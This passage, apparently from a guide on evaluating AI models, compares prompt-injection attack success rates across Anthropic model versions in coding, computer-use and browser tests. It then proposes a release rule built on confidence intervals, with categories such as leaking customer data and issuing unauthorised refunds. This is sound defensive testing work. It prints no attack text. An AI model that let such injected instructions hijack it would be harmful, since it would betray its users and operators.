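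Anthropic also did a bridge run, using the old attacker on both models. Without extended thinking, the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts fell from 28.6% on Opus 4.5 to 7.14% on Opus 4.6. The test has only 14 cases, so this is a drop from four successes to one. The browser test gives much better evidence that Opus 4.6 was harder to hijack. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 73 of 389 scenarios on Opus 4.5 and in 8 on Opus 4.6.

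#### A step back, and one result that disagrees

By contrast, Anthropic reports in the card for Opus 4.8 that the model was less robust than Opus 4.7 on most tests. With thinking on and no safeguards, single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, up from 2.34%, although the two models did about equally badly when attackers had 200 attempts. In computer use, attackers succeeded in 7 of the 14 cases within 200 attempts, up from 1. An outsider can't tell whether that rise is statistically significant, because that depends on whether the one case in which attackers beat Opus 4.7 was among the seven. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.03 if it was and *p* = 0.07 if it wasn't.

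Anthropic also ran a one-week bug bounty with Gray Swan, in which red-teamers attacked several models without knowing which was which. This design is strong for comparing versions because the same people attack all of them in the same week and can't hold back or try harder against a particular one. Opus 4.8 also ranked behind Opus 4.7 in this test.

Only in the browser test did Opus 4.8 appear harder to attack than Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 78.3% on Opus 4.7. But the red-teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage, and Anthropic notes that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The decline in robustness from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the other tests therefore seems real.

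Anthropic reports that, without safeguards and with extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. If the attacks were still the ones made for Opus 4.7, the test replayed old attacks and doesn't show what an attacker who adapts to Opus 5 could do.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That figure presumably applies to Opus 5 with safeguards, since some attempts succeeded without them. Opus 4.8 without thinking had already reached zero with safeguards, so the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% is better evidence of progress.

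Together, the cards show that resistance to prompt injection improved from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, fell from 4.7 to 4.8, and improved again with Opus 5, at least against the attacks used. Their results can't be joined into a single trend from 2025 to 2026, and Anthropic warns against comparing the new coding results with those in earlier cards.

#### Figures that moved to the wrong test

Secondary reports can introduce errors. VentureBeat gave the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 in coding as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The coding table in Anthropic's system card lists 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, with extended thinking. The Decoder attributes the same three figures VentureBeat gave to Gray Swan's general benchmark, which is probably correct.

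A reader could have noticed the problem without opening the card, because VentureBeat's comparison table lists 4.7% for one attempt and 0% for 200. The share of goals reached at least once can't fall as attempts increase, so the two figures had to come from different tests. The 0% figure comes from the computer-use test.

### From a trend to a release decision

A team can use the same form to decide whether to release a version, but it needs to fix the rule before it sees the results. For each category of attack, it sets the largest rise in the success rate that it would accept, with lower limits for more serious harm. It then compares the confidence interval for the change with that limit:

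- If the whole interval lies below the limit, the version passes.
- If the whole interval lies above it, the version fails.
- If the interval includes the limit, there is not enough evidence.

Here is the rule applied to version 3.2. The four categories add up to the 400 goals in the form.

| Test | Largest acceptable rise | Measured change (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers' data | 1 point | −9 (−15.3 to −2.7) | Pass |
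| Unauthorised refunds | 2 points | +1 (−5.5 to +7.5) | Not enough evidence |
| False statements about company policy | 5 points | −4 (−10.7 to +2.7) | Pass |
| Offensive content | 5 points | −4 (−10.1 to +2.1) | Pass |
| Legitimate requests refused | 3 points | +2 (−0.4 to +4.4) | Not enough evidence |
| New high-severity weaknesses | None | 1 | Fail |

The company doesn't release version 3.2, even though attacks succeed a third less often overall. The developers have to fix W-031 first. The team then repeats the whole test, because a fix for refunds could affect the other categories.

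Without the third outcome, the team would have to count the refund result as a pass or a fail, though the data support neither. Cisco's proposed 3-point limit has this problem because it compares only the measured rise with a threshold. A rule that treats "no significant rise" as a pass is worse because a smaller test is easier to pass.

The team also has to decide in advance what to do if there isn't enough evidence. It could run more attempts, release the version with refunds switched off or subject to human approval, or leave the decision to a named person who gives written reasons. More testing isn't always practical. Given how much the refund results vary here, the team would need roughly 1,060 goals in that category for just a 50% chance of passing a version that hadn't changed. If it can't write that many, a limit of 2 points is unrealistic for this test, and it is better to find that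 out before the release date.

Having too many categories causes a similar problem. Suppose a company tests ten categories, and each test is large enough that an unchanged version passes it 80% of the time. If the results are independent, that version passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Requiring a pass in every category will therefore hold up many good versions, though it doesn't make it easier for a bad one to get through. It may work better to set strict limits for a few broad categories and report the rest only for information.

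Security also has to be weighed against usefulness. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced new browser safeguards that raised about one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. Attacks got past them in 3 of 389 scenarios, compared with 1 for the old safeguards. That looks like a good trade-off, and the difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic conceded a slight regression in coding but called the model a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. Readers can't check that judgement because Anthropic gave no false-positive rates beside those results. A company that sets limits for both robustness and false positives beforehand, as in the table, can show that it didn't choose the trade-off to suit the result.

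Limiting how much the attack success rate can rise from one version to the next also allows security to decline slowly. A version that is 1.5 points worse than its predecessor may pass a 2-point limit if the test is large enough, and after six such releases the system would be 9 points worse. So the team should also set a ceiling for the success rate itself, or compare each version with the best earlier version as well as the previous one.
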